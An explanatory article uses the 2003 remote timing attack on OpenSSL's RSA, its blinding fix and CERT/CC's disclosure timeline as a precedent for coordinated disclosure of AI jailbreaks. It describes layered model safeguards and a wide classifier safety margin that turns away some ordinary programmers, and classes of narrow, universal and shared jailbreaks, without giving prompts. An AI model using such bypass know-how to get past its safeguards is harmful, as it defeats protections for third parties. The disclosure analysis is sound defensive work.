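# The disclosure of the 2003 SSL timing attack as a precedent for disclosing AI jailbreaks

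## What vulnerability disclosure and jailbreaks are

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about a security flaw. Much of the difficulty is in deciding who should hear about a flaw that affects many operators, in what order, and when. The software's makers need to know so that they can repair it, and the organisations running it need to know so that they will install the repair. But each extra person who knows might leak the news or use it, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired system.

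The question came up in 2003, when David Brumley and Dan Boneh of Stanford University showed that an attacker could recover a web server's secret key by timing its replies. The flaw affected dozens of software makers. The question comes up again with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards, because some jailbreaks work on chatbots from several companies. The more alike the flaws are, the more the older case can guide the newer ones. The two fields sometimes use different words for the same things.

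### Coordinated disclosure and its alternatives

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the people who can fix a flaw learn about it before the public does, on a schedule the parties agree on. Until the agreed date, the flaw is under embargo, meaning that those who know about it have agreed not to publish it. The standard handbook is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

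CERT/CC names five roles in *Understanding CVD*. A finder discovers the flaw and a reporter notifies the vendor. One person usually does both, and "finder" commonly covers both roles. The vendor makes the product; for AI, that is the developer of the model. A deployer runs the product in its own service and must apply the fix. A bank with a web server is a deployer, and so is a shop whose help desk runs on someone else's AI model. The coordinator is a third party that passes the report along and helps the vendors act together. One organisation can hold several roles, and CERT/CC has held all five at various times. Users are not on the list, although their passwords and messages are often at stake, and they generally learn of the flaw when the public does.

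Handling a vulnerability begins with discovery, followed by reporting, checking, repair, public announcement and finally deployment, when the repair reaches the machines that need it. Deployment comes after the announcement because the vendor of installed software often cannot update its customers' computers itself. It has to tell customers to update, and attackers can read the same announcement. A company that runs its own product as an online service is both vendor and deployer, so it can finish the repair before it tells anyone. Most of the best-known chatbots work this way. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, however, and its developer has no control over the copies.

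CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* compares other ways to handle a flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically including working attack code, sometimes without warning the vendor. Its defenders argue that customers can then protect themselves and demand action, and that other researchers can reproduce and confirm the finding. However, attackers get the same instructions on the same day, possibly before a fix exists.

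At the other extreme, the finder or the vendor never discloses the flaw. Vendors may stay silent to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders do so hoping that nobody malicious will find the same flaw. It is hard to say how often they are right. CERT/CC points out that data on silence are scarce because the flaws remain hidden from the public.

Two options lie in between. A vendor can warn only its own customers, which works if it can reach all of them but is often impractical for open-source or widely used software. Or the finder can publish a limited account, with enough detail for users to protect themselves but without the attack code, to slow attackers while the repair spreads. Coordinated disclosure can end with either a limited or a full account. It differs from the other approaches by giving the vendor a head start, though people disagree about how long that should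 last. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor.

### CERT/CC, vulnerability notes and CVE numbers

CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, does not try to handle every flaw. According to its *Vulnerability Notes Database*, it gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors, safety, critical infrastructure or national security, and to sectors that are new to disclosure. It may also step in when a finder and a vendor have stopped making progress.

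When a case becomes public, CERT/CC writes a vulnerability note. Its database holds more than 3,500 notes covering over 2,300 vendors, and most of the notes resulted from private coordination. A note describes the flaw, what an attacker could gain and what to do about it. For each vendor, it also lists the date CERT/CC notified them, the vendor's statement if there is one, and a status of "Affected", "Not Affected" or "Unknown".

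These entries are easy to misread. According to CERT/CC's *Field Descriptions*, "Unknown" can mean that a vendor never answered or that CERT/CC never managed to contact it. The notification date is sometimes the day the vendor contacted CERT/CC first, or the earliest day the vendor is known to have been aware of the flaw. A vendor stays listed as "Affected" after it has issued a repair, so the list doesn't show who is still exposed. CERT/CC's note on the 2003 attack lists 116 vendors: 37 affected, 23 not affected and 56 unknown. Apache, which made a widely used web server, is listed as unknown because it sent no statement, but in the same entry CERT/CC tells people running Apache that they need a repaired version of the underlying software.

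A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one specific flaw, so that people in different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. The 2003 flaw is CVE-2003-0147 in that system and VU#997481 in CERT/CC's. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. The number does not indicate how dangerous a flaw is. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists but does not establish whether to fix it first.

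When a flaw appears in several products, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give them a single CVE number if they are vulnerable because they share the faulty code. If they do not share it, or if the assigner cannot tell, each product should get its own number.

### SSL/TLS, RSA and the shared library

SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) and its successor TLS (Transport Layer Security) are the protocols that encrypt traffic between a browser and a website. In 2003, connections commonly began with RSA, a system in which anyone can encrypt a message but only one party can decrypt it. The server's owner picks two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $N = pq$ together with a number $e$. That pair is the public key. The private key is another number, $d$. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can easily compute $d$ from $e$, but as far as anyone knew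 in 2003, this was impractical for everyone else if the primes were large enough. To start a connection, the browser chooses a secret $m$ and sends $c = m^e \bmod N$, the remainder when $m^e$ is divided by $N$. The server recovers the secret as $m = c^d \bmod N$, and both sides use it to derive the keys that encrypt the rest of the conversation. The primes must stay secret because anyone who learns $q$ can divide $N$ by it to get $p$, compute $d$, and then pose as the server or read traffic recorded earlier.

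Few programmers write the code for this arithmetic themselves. Most use a library of ready-made code, and a popular one in 2003 was OpenSSL, which was free. Version 2.0 of the Apache web server relied on it for SSL/TLS, and Red Hat shipped it with its version of Linux. The developers of FreSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, told CERT/CC that their default version was exactly as vulnerable as the copy of OpenSSL it was built with. A flaw in such a library therefore affects many products, even when their makers' own code is not at fault. Fixing the library provides a repair for all of them, but each product still has to be updated to use it.

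### How an AI model is guarded

Large language models learn from a very wide range of text, and some of what they can do as a result is dangerous, so developers add safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its safeguards in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an account of how Claude Fable 5 returned to service after a dispute over a jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its safeguards sound strong, but its description is a useful guide to their parts.

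The developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check what a user asks and what the model produces, and block whatever looks harmful. The developer also reviews past use for patterns of misuse and can then act against the accounts involved. Anthropic does not regard any one layer as a perfect defence and relies on an attacker having to beat several.

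A classifier will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. In computer security, for example, a request to find flaws in a program could come from the program's owner or from an attacker. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block these ambiguous requests, along with a further band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so the model turns away some programmers with ordinary questions. The margin also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary has usually reached only safe material.

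### Narrow, universal and shared jailbreaks

Fortune (2026), reporting on the same dispute, described the worry about jailbreaks much as the developers do, as hostile users getting around guardrails meant to prevent malicious use. Jailbreaks differ enormously in how much they let a user obtain. In Anthropic's account, the mildest kind reaches only into the safety margin or a little way into the ambiguous zone. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific thing the developer meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic considers it the most serious. Anthropic drew these boundaries itself, and in June 2026 it saw no consensus among AI companies on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak.

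A shared jailbreak works on models from more than one vendor. In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), CERT/CC described two that worked with almost identical wording on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Being shared is separate from being universal, since a jailbreak can draw only one kind of answer from eight chatbots, and a universal one may work on only one company's model. Shared jailbreaks matter most in deciding whom to tell, because the finder has several rival companies to notify instead of one, and any of them might fix the problem early and so reveal the jailbreak to people attacking the others.

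That is close to the situation in 2003, with one important difference. The products affected then often used the same cryptographic library, OpenSSL, whereas nobody has identified a component shared by competing AI models as the cause of these jailbreaks. CERT/CC inferred a "systemic weakness" from the fact that the same words work everywhere. Each developer has to repair its own model, and blocking the exact wording in the report may not be enough, because jailbreaks come in classes that exploit the same weakness with different phrasing. In an undated page called *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic drew a comparison with coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity and argued that model developers need a process for warning one another about significant risks. It was piloting one with other AI companies.

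### Jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws

AI products can have ordinary software flaws. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes several in ChatGPT that could let an attacker extract private information from a user's chat history and stored memories. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, the system exposes no one's data, and any harm falls on third parties later.

OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers is based on this distinction (OpenAI, 2025). It covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems in what a model says or does, which OpenAI handles through separate channels. Conventional flaws on OpenAI's own servers generally don't get CVE numbers either.

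The CVE Program's rules are less clear on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. They define a vulnerability partly by damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which a jailbreak need not cause, and partly as anything that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", which a jailbreak arguably does. The rules also exclude the ability to get around an inherently imperfect detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation of it is itself flawed. A safety classifier looks very much like an imperfect detection technique. However, assigners cannot refuse a CVE number solely because the product is AI, and they should lean towards assigning a number when they cannot reach a clear decision. CERT/CC called a jailbreak a vulnerability in January 2025, when it published a note on a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model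 titled *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*.

Data leaks are not always easy to classify either. One of the flaws that Tenable reported was a way to bypass ChatGPT's safety features. The security company Zafran wrote in a blog post, *No CVE, no problem*, that ChatGPT flaws which might leak personal data typically get no CVE number when they arise from the system's behaviour, because there is no discrete defect to patch.

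A jailbreak is also harder to confirm than a faulty line of code. The same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so one success shows little about how often it works. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) lists statistical validity as one of two main differences between flaws in machine-learning models and flaws in traditional software. A model can also produce false evidence of a breach. When CERT/CC sent DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, one of the shared jailbreaks in 2025, the example appeared to show the model revealing its internal parameters and hidden instructions. DeepSeek investigated, concluded that the model had made them up, and classed the report as a jailbreak rather than a leak.

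## The 2003 timing attack and the repair that stops it

A timing attack extracts a secret by measuring how long a system takes to respond. Before 2003, researchers had aimed these attacks mainly at smart cards and similar hardware. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that one could recover the private key of an ordinary web server from another building. This disproved two beliefs that had made web servers look safe: that a server runs too many programs at once for anyone to time it accurately, and that the usual methods of speeding up RSA also protected it.

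### Kocher's attack and the two beliefs

Paul Kocher was the first to show how to recover a complete key from the running time of an operation alone. He told Jeffrey Yost in *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher* (2023) that the published methods of codebreaking needed far more computing power than he had, but timing let him find keys from dozens, hundreds or thousands of operations. He released a draft to everyone at once in *Announce* (1995), a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, to warn people quickly. Several leading cryptographers had already seen the result, as had the browser maker Netscape, which paid him a $1,000 bounty.

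The full paper, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, appeared in 1996. RSA decryption raises a number to the secret power $d$. A simple program goes through the binary digits of $d$, squaring its running result at every digit and also multiplying by the input when the digit is 1. That multiplication takes slightly longer for some inputs than for others. An attacker who knows the first few digits can repeat the calculation up to that point and predict which inputs would make the next multiplication slow. If the system is slower on those inputs, the multiplication took place and the next digit is 1. With 250 timings on a PC, Kocher could tell a right guess from a wrong one more than 85% of the time. A wrong guess is easy to notice because all the later predictions fail, and the attacker can then go back and correct it.

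To repeat the calculation, though, the attacker has to know which number the program divides by when it takes remainders. In a simple program that number is $N$, which is public. Fast RSA software divides by the secret primes $p$ and $q$ instead, so an attacker who doesn't know them can't repeat its calculations. This method uses the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose $p = 61$ and $q = 53$, so that $N = 3233$, and the server has to decrypt 2790. It calculates that the message leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 61 and 12 when divided by 53. The only number below 3233 that fits both is 65, so that is the message. Doing two small calculations instead of one large one can make decryption up to four times as fast.

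Kocher left open whether someone could attack those two calculations directly. Acıiçmez, Schindler and Koç (2005) write in *Improving Brumley and Boneh Timing Attack on Unprotected SSL Implementations* that people thought for years that this kind of RSA was immune. Werner Schindler published an attack on it in 2000 that needed only about 300 timings under ideal conditions. But OpenSSL combined several optimisations, and according to Brumley and Boneh, neither Kocher's attack nor Schindler's worked against it in practice.

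The belief that noise would prevent the attack was partly guesswork. In *Re: Kocher's RSA attack*, Phill Hallam-Baker (1995) wrote that random delays on the internet would probably hide the timing of the cryptography, but he admitted that he was writing from a conference and didn't have the mathematics with him. He thought smart cards were a more likely target. A month later, Burt Kaliski, chief scientist of RSA Laboratories, took the opposite view. His January 1996 bulletin, *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems*, put interactive protocols such as SSL among the systems at greatest risk, because an attacker can take enough measurements to average out the noise.

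Kaliski was right, and he published a defence in the same bulletin. So SSL software makers had a warning and a remedy seven years before Brumley and Boneh's paper, but no demonstration against a real server. Most commercial vendors had dismissed timing leaks as insignificant, according to IEEE's *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security*, a news item on Kocher's result.

### Why OpenSSL's timing depended on the input

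Two features of OpenSSL's arithmetic made some numbers slower to decrypt than others.

The first is a step called an extra reduction. To avoid slow divisions by $q$, OpenSSL used Montgomery reduction, a method that replaces them with fast divisions by a power of two, $R$. The result sometimes comes out too large, and the program then has to subtract $q$ once more, which takes a little longer. Schindler had worked out how often this happens. When the number entering the calculation is $g$, the chance of an extra reduction in a multiplication by $g$ is

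$$\Pr[\text{extra reduction}] = \frac{g \bmod q}{2R}.$$

The chance rises as $g$ approaches $q$ from below. Once $g$ passes $q$, the remainder restarts from zero and the chance drops sharply. With the toy prime $q = 53$ and $R = 64$, the chance is 52/128 (about 41%) for $g = 52$ and 1/128 (less than 1%) for $g = 54$. Numbers just below $q$ should therefore take longer to decrypt than numbers just above it.

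OpenSSL also had two routines for multiplying large numbers. It used a fast one, Karatsuba multiplication, when both numbers filled the same number of 32-bit words of memory, and a slower one when they did not. If $g$ is just above $q$, its remainder is small and fills fewer words, so OpenSSL uses the slower routine. This has the opposite effect on timing, making numbers just above $q$ slower to process.

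The two effects partly cancel, but not everywhere. In most of Brumley and Boneh's tests, the extra reductions mattered more for roughly the first 32 binary digits of $q$, and the choice of routine mattered more after that. Their method can use either effect because it relies only on the size of the change in the server's timing when the attacker's number crosses $q$, not on its direction.

That lets the attacker search for $q$ one binary digit at a time. The digits already known limit $q$ to a range. The attacker times the server on the number at the bottom of that range and on the number at its midpoint. A large difference in time means that $q$ lies between the two numbers, so its next digit is 0. A small difference means that $q$ lies above both, so the digit is 1. The attacker then repeats the test on the remaining half of the range. In a 1024-bit key, $q$ has about 512 binary digits,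 but the attacker needs only the first 256, because an algorithm by Don Coppersmith can compute the rest.

An attacker can make the server decrypt a number of the attacker's choosing, because the server has to decrypt a message before it can check whether the message makes sense. The attacker sends this number at the start of a connection, in place of the browser's encrypted secret. The server decrypts it, gets nonsense and eventually sends an error. The attacker never sees the decrypted value and only needs to measure how long the server takes to reply.

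### The experiments

Brumley and Boneh attacked OpenSSL 0.9.7 on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 running Red Hat Linux. The timing difference they were looking for was only about 0.05% of the running time, partly because OpenSSL rarely multiplied directly by the attacker's number. Acıiçmez and colleagues later calculated that the attacker could learn something from only about six of the roughly 1,250 modular multiplications in a decryption.

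Brumley and Boneh made up for this with repetition. They timed each number seven times, and taking the median removed most of the noise. Even five timings were enough to bring the variation below about 8 microseconds. They also replaced each number with a run of 400 consecutive ones and added up the times, so that a tiny difference became a larger one. Each binary digit required two such runs, one for the bottom of the range and one for the midpoint, and they needed 256 digits:

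$$2 \times 400 \times 7 \times 256 = 1{,}433{,}600 \text{ queries}.$$

A typical attack of this size took about two hours, at roughly 200 queries a second. It was tried on several randomly generated 1024-bit keys and recovered them all, although a stretch of digits in one key became clear only after the run was doubled to 800 numbers.

The first tests were between two programs on the same machine. This is a realistic threat, since a customer of a web hosting company might steal the key of another customer whose website is on the same computer. Brumley and Boneh then tested the attack between two computers connected by a single switch, and the signal was about as clear as before. Finally, they attacked an Apache web server about half a mile away across the Stanford campus, and the attack still worked with three routers and several switches in the path.

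"Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical" estimates that a total difference of about one millisecond was enough to read a digit, and concludes that networks whose delays vary by less than that are vulnerable. In 2003, campus and office networks fit that description better than the open internet did, and the paper reports no test over a long-distance connection. "Remote" in the title means from another machine, possibly in another building. An attacker would probably have needed a computer fairly close to the server, which was not hard to get at a university or a hosting company.

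The results also varied in ways that made it hard for people to judge their own risk. Apache was easier to attack than stunnel, another program that used the same OpenSSL library. When OpenSSL was built without the usual compiler optimisations, the attack recovered the key in fewer than 359,000 queries. In one test, Brumley and Boneh added six do-nothing instructions to the program making the measurements, and the timing difference for one digit changed direction. A small efficiency patch they had written, which OpenSSL's developers had accepted for a future version, changed the pattern again. A developer could therefore test one version, find no leak, and introduce one with the next unrelated change.

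### How blinding works

RSA blinding disguises the number before the server decrypts it. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, suggested it as a defence within days of Kocher's announcement. Lars Johansson copied Rivest's post to the Cypherpunks list in *Blinding against Kocher's timing attacks* (1995). Kocher also describes a version in his paper and credits the underlying technique to earlier work on digital signatures.

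The method relies on the fact that RSA respects multiplication: decrypting a product gives the product of the decryptions. The server picks a secret random number $r$ and encrypts it with its own public key to get $r^e$. It multiplies the incoming ciphertext $c$ by that, and decrypts the result:

$$(c \cdot r^e)^d = c^d \cdot r^{ed} = m \cdot r \pmod N.$$

The last step works because decrypting $r^e$ gives $r$. The server then has the message multiplied by $r$, which it knows and can divide out.

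The toy key from earlier has $N = 3233$ and $e = 17$, and its private exponent is $d = 2753$. The message 65 encrypts to 2790. If the server picks $r = 7$:

1. It computes $7^{17} \bmod 3233 = 2369$.
2. It multiplies the ciphertext by this number: $2790 \times 2369 \bmod 3233 = 1258$.
3. It decrypts 1258 instead of 2790, and gets 455.
4. It divides by 7 and gets 65.

The division comes out evenly in this example, but in general the server multiplies by the inverse of $r$, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by $r$ modulo $N$. The inverse of 7 is 462, and $455 \times 462 \bmod 3233$ is again 65.

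Brumley and Boneh's paper misprints the decryption step as $x^e/r$, where $x$ is the blinded number. The exponent should be $d$, and the same error appears in their own PDF. In the toy case, the printed formula leads to 75 instead of 65. The correct version is in Kaliski's bulletin and on RSA's website, as quoted by Johansson (1995) in *Re: Blinding against Kocher's timing attacks*. On the website, RSA's staff described Kocher's attack as "academically interesting" and easy to defend against.

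### Why blinding stops the whole method

The attacker in 2003 chose two numbers and compared how long the server took to process each. With blinding, the server never performs its slow calculation on either number. It picks a new $r$ each time, and the same ciphertext 2790 becomes 1258 when $r = 7$ and 2655 when $r = 10$.

The protection works whatever numbers the attacker sends. Suppose $r$ is equally likely to be any number below $N$ that shares no factor with $N$. Encryption only shuffles those numbers, so $r^e$ is also equally likely to be any of them. Multiplying by $c$ shuffles them again, so the number the server decrypts is equally likely to be any of them, whatever $c$ was. (A $c$ that shares a factor with $N$ is an exception, but an attacker who had one could already compute the key.) Any two inputs the attacker chooses therefore have the same average decryption time, and more measurements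 will not reveal a difference.

Blinding is better than adding random delays because it removes the link between the attacker's input and the timing signal, while delays only make the signal harder to find. Kocher considered random delays and rejected them because an attacker can compensate by taking more measurements, and the number required grows only with the square of the noise. In his example, an attacker could break a system with 1,000 timings when its running time varied by about 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays that varied by a full second would raise the requirement to about 10 million timings, but it would also make every user wait several seconds.

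Blinding works regardless of which part of the arithmetic leaks. It leaves the extra reductions and the two multiplication routines unchanged, but the attacker can no longer control them. When Brumley and Boneh repeated their attack on Apache with OpenSSL 0.9.7b, which blinds by default, it failed. In 2005, Acıiçmez and colleagues made the attack more than ten times as efficient by exploiting a different set of multiplications, but they had to turn blinding off to run it. They concluded that blinding would prevent their attack and all the earlier timing attacks they discussed, including Kocher's and Schindler's.

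A server that uses blinding also doesn't need to detect attacks. It handles every connection the same way, and honest users still get the right answer. A safety classifier on an AI model, by contrast, has to distinguish hostile requests from honest ones.

Kocher pointed out that blinding does not mathematically guarantee safety, because someone could design a program whose timing revealed the key even on random inputs. The average running time can also still reveal how many of the exponent's binary digits are 1, though not which ones. The blinding steps themselves must not leak information either. Rivest wanted them to take a fixed time, while Kaliski considered this concern only theoretical, provided that $r$ changes from one operation to the next.

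### The alternatives and the cost

Brumley and Boneh considered two other defences and ranked both below blinding. One was to rewrite the code so that its running time never depends on the input. OpenSSL would always use the same multiplication routine and always carry out the extra subtraction, discarding the result when it wasn't needed. They thought such code would be harder to write and maintain. Compilers, which turn source code into working programs, are also designed to remove unnecessary work, so a compiler might delete the unused subtraction, and the defence with it, without warning. Their own tests, in which a few idle instructions or a small patch changed the timing, make this worry more convincing.

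The other option was to hold back every answer until the end of a fixed time step. The cryptographer Matt Blaze had written a library for this soon after Kocher's announcement, and it didn't require changing the RSA code. But every decryption has to take as long as the slowest possible one, or some information still leaks. Kocher added that a server that finishes early and waits may respond faster to other requests, which an attacker could also notice.

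Blinding needs a good source of random numbers and some extra arithmetic, and Brumley and Boneh considered neither a significant problem for OpenSSL. They put the slowdown at 2% to 10%, depending on the implementation, citing a 1995 RSA press release rather than their own measurements. OpenSSL's *Timing-based attacks on RSA keys* (2003), the advisory that came with the patch, estimated "a few percent". Computing a new $r$ and its inverse from scratch is slow, but Kocher had shown that a server can square the previous pair of blinding numbers instead. With this method, blinding adds four full-size multiplications to a decryption that already takes more than a thousand half-size ones.

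OpenSSL had offered blinding as an option before the attack. Its developers acknowledged in the advisory that most servers would not have been using it, because programs using OpenSSL for SSL or TLS could not easily turn it on. Their patch turned blinding on by default.

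## Who was told when in 2003

OpenSSL released its patch on 17 March 2003. CERT/CC had told OpenSSL's developers about the attack 34 days earlier and most other vendors only five days earlier, according to its note on the flaw. The note gives notification dates for 106 of the 116 vendors it lists. Those dates and the participants' e-mails from the time document the disclosure almost day by day.

### A month for a few vendors, a day or two for the rest

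On 11 February, CERT/CC notified six vendors: OpenSSL, Microsoft, Netscape, RSA Security, and the developers of libgcrypt and cryptlib, two smaller cryptographic libraries. All six produced cryptographic code that other people's programs used. CERT/CC notified the developers of Crypto++, another cryptographic library, on 25 February and Sun Microsystems on 28 February. On 12 March, it notified 96 vendors. It seems to have written to almost everyone it dealt with, whether or not their products were likely to be affected. The developers of adns, a program that looks up internet addresses, replied that it "does not do any crypto", and four other recipients replied that their products did not use RSA.

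The public heard a day later, when Brumley (2003) announced the paper in *Vulnerability in OpenSSL*, a message to the widely read security mailing list Bugtraq. He sent it at 15:59:59 Pacific time on 13 March, one second before midnight in London, which is partly why some accounts date publication to the 13th and others, including CERT/CC's, to the 14th. A few hours later, Chris Wysopal sent another list the abstract and a link in *OpenSSL Private Key Disclosure* (2003). Depending on when CERT/CC sent its warning from Pittsburgh, vendors on the 12 March list had between 19 and 43 hours before Brumley's message.

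Neither CERT/CC's note nor Brumley's messages explain the short notice or mention an agreed embargo date. CERT/CC may have wanted the libraries repaired first, since most other vendors could only pass the repair on. It may have worried about leaks. Or it may have learned late that the paper was about to appear and warned everyone it could. That same month, CERT/CC gave more notice of a flaw in Kerberos, a system for logging in to networks. It told vendors including Apple and 3Com on 5 March, and the finders did not plan to publish until June. That makes the third explanation somewhat more likely, but it is still a guess.

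The projects behind the two programs that Brumley and Boneh had attacked, stunnel and mod_ssl (the module that connected the Apache web server to OpenSSL), may have had no warning. CERT/CC has no notification date for either. Brumley wrote to both projects' user lists himself. His message to stunnel's users, which Brian Hatch reprinted in *Stunnel* (2003), went out nine minutes after the Bugtraq announcement. He wrote that he and Boneh had notified CERT "about a month ago", so the readers might already have heard. He told mod_ssl's users and OpenSSL's developers the same, so he apparently did not know whether CERT/CC had passed his report to OpenSSL, the most important vendor.

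CERT/CC's date for OpenSSL is therefore less reliable than it looks, especially since such dates do not always mark a message from CERT/CC. Some vendors may also have heard about the attack informally. Mark Cox, who opened Red Hat's bug report on it on 14 March, was also a member of the OpenSSL team.

CERT/CC also gave early warnings to non-vendors. Members of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, paid for advance notice of flaws, as McWilliams (2003) reported for Wired in *Leaked Bug Alerts Cause a Stir*. In January 2003 the security researcher Mark Litchfield threatened to boycott CERT/CC after learning that these members received his company's findings weeks before the public did. CERT/CC's manager replied, in eWeek's *NGS Software to Cease All Future Work With CERT*, that the policy was on its website and should not have surprised Litchfield. The list of notified vendors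 does not include the Alliance, so it doesn't show whether paying members heard about the timing attack early.

### From publication to patch

Ben Laurie (2003), a member of the OpenSSL team, posted the advisory and patch to several mailing lists at 08:47 GMT on 17 March, under the title *Timing Attack on OpenSSL*. That was about 81 hours after Brumley's announcement. The changed files in the patch are timestamped 10:34 GMT on 16 March, so someone was still working on them after the paper appeared.

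The timestamp shows only when the file was last saved, and the developers could have discussed the change privately for weeks. But they released OpenSSL 0.9.6i with blinding off on 19 February, eight days after CERT/CC's notification date. In Red Hat's bug report, *New timing attack on OpenSSL applications*, Cox (2003) wrote on 14 March that enabling blinding was "not trivial", and added three days later that the OpenSSL team was working on a patch. Publication seems to have done more to bring about the finished repair than the month of private notice did.

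The February release also caused some confusion, because it had fixed a different timing leak. A few hours after Laurie's post, Christopher Fowler (2003) replied to the lists to ask whether the advisory was new, since he had patched his systems for a timing attack two weeks earlier.

Laurie expected a full release of OpenSSL to follow "shortly", but it took until 10 April, when Richard Levitte (2003) announced the new versions in *OpenSSL 0.9.7b and 0.9.6j released*. Some projects had already taken the patch straight from the mailing list. Matthias Scheler (2003) added it to NetBSD's 1.6 branch on 20 March, and his *CVS commit* cites Laurie's Bugtraq post as the source. Red Hat released updated packages on 1 April.

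| Date in 2003 | What happened | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | CERT/CC notifies OpenSSL and five other vendors | 0 |
| 25 February | CERT/CC notifies Crypto++ | 14 |
| 28 February | CERT/CC notifies Sun | 17 |
| 12 March | CERT/CC notifies 96 more vendors | 29 |
| 13 March | Brumley announces the paper | 30 |
| 15 March | CERT/CC's draft note leaks | 32 |
| 17 March | OpenSSL publishes its patch | 34 |
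| 25 March | CERT/CC publishes its note | 42 |
| 1 April | Red Hat releases updated packages | 49 |
| 10 April | OpenSSL releases versions 0.9.7b and 0.9.6j | 58 |
| 15 April | CERT/CC's notification date for GnuTLS | 63 |

### The leaked draft

On the evening of 15 March, someone using the name hack4life (2003) posted a document to the Full Disclosure mailing list under the subject line *Timing attack against RSA private keys*. The document was labelled a draft of Vulnerability Note VU#997481 and marked "NOT FOR PUBLIC DISTRIBUTION".

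The document was genuine. It has the same number and named writer, Art Manion, as the note CERT/CC published ten days later, and several passages match almost word for word. In *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* (Fisher, 2003), Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's work on vulnerabilities, confirmed that hack4life had copied the text of this draft and two others, which hack4life posted the same weekend, from messages to vendors.

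The leak did little harm in this case, because the paper had been public for two days and contained far more detail. The other two drafts were more damaging. One described the Kerberos flaw, and its finders at MIT released their advisory and patch on 17 March instead of in June. The other described a flaw in widely used code from Sun. The person who found it had agreed to stay quiet for several weeks while vendors prepared repairs, but the advisory came out on 19 March. According to McWilliams, one of the MIT researchers asked the list's moderator to remove the Kerberos draft from the archive, but the moderator refused.

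About 50 vendors had received all three drafts, by Hernan's estimate. CERT/CC had encrypted them, but encryption does not prevent a leak when a recipient's computer is compromised or a recipient decides to publish. Hack4life told reporters that the documents were "stolen in a recent computer intrusion". CERT/CC doubted this and thought a member of a vendor's development team had probably leaked them. The leaks continued on 21 March, when hack4life posted a CERT/CC e-mail about another problem and promised more every week (Fisher 2003, *More CERT Documents Leaked*). They resumed in June, with a flaw in PDF readers that CERT/CC had planned to announce a week later. By then CERT/CC's manager was confident that the source was either an insider or a break-in at one of the vendors, but did not know which vendor (Roberts 2003, *Hacker tips CERT's hand on Linux/PDF flaw*). Hack4life gave "fun and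 amusement" as the main motive and anger at CERT/CC's slowness to publish as a secondary one.

The draft is also evidence of what CERT/CC was telling vendors. It refers to "the present (February 2003)", so CERT/CC wrote at least part of it before the mass notification of 12 March. It describes an attack on a "simplified model" of a web server over a closed network. By the time Brumley wrote to Bugtraq, he and Boneh had also recovered keys from Apache and stunnel. The draft warned that real servers might be vulnerable and named mod_ssl as a program that failed to use blinding. Still, a vendor with only this text in February had less reason to hurry than one who read the paper in March. It isn't clear whether the first six vendors received this version or an earlier one.

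### Why the repair was quick

OpenSSL already offered blinding as an option, so its developers did not have to write a defence. The option was hard to reach because a web server normally calls OpenSSL's SSL functions, which then call its RSA functions, and blinding had to be turned on through an RSA function.

The patch sets a flag on every RSA key that a program creates, and OpenSSL prepares the blinding numbers when the program first uses the key. Programs can still turn blinding off, but they "would be ill-advised to do so in most cases", according to OpenSSL's change log.

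Changing the default also reduced the number of people who had to do something. Cox noted in Red Hat's bug report that only OpenSSL would need an update, not the programs linked to it. OpenSSL was more cautious in its advisory and told people to rebuild all affected applications as well. Both could be right, because a program that loads a shared copy of the library gets the fix when it restarts, but a program with its own copy built in has to be rebuilt.

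Developers could fix the problem one application at a time. Hatch wrote patches that forced stunnel to use blinding, and mod_ssl's developers released a new version by 19 March. In *Enable RSA blinding*, Florian Weimer (2003) of the University of Stuttgart suggested on 14 March that OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, should make the necessary calls itself, and the next version did. But this approach relied on every project noticing the problem and knowing which functions to call.

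libgcrypt offers a useful comparison, since CERT/CC's notification date for it is the same as for OpenSSL. It had no countermeasures, and its developers told CERT/CC in March that they were still working on a solution, which programs would probably have to enable for themselves. On 16 April, 64 days after the first notice, the developers of GnuTLS, an SSL/TLS library built on libgcrypt, said that GnuTLS was still vulnerable. Blinding was by then in libgcrypt's development code but not in a proper release. CERT/CC's notification date for GnuTLS is only the day before that statement, even though Brumley and Boneh had named GnuTLS in the introduction to their paper.

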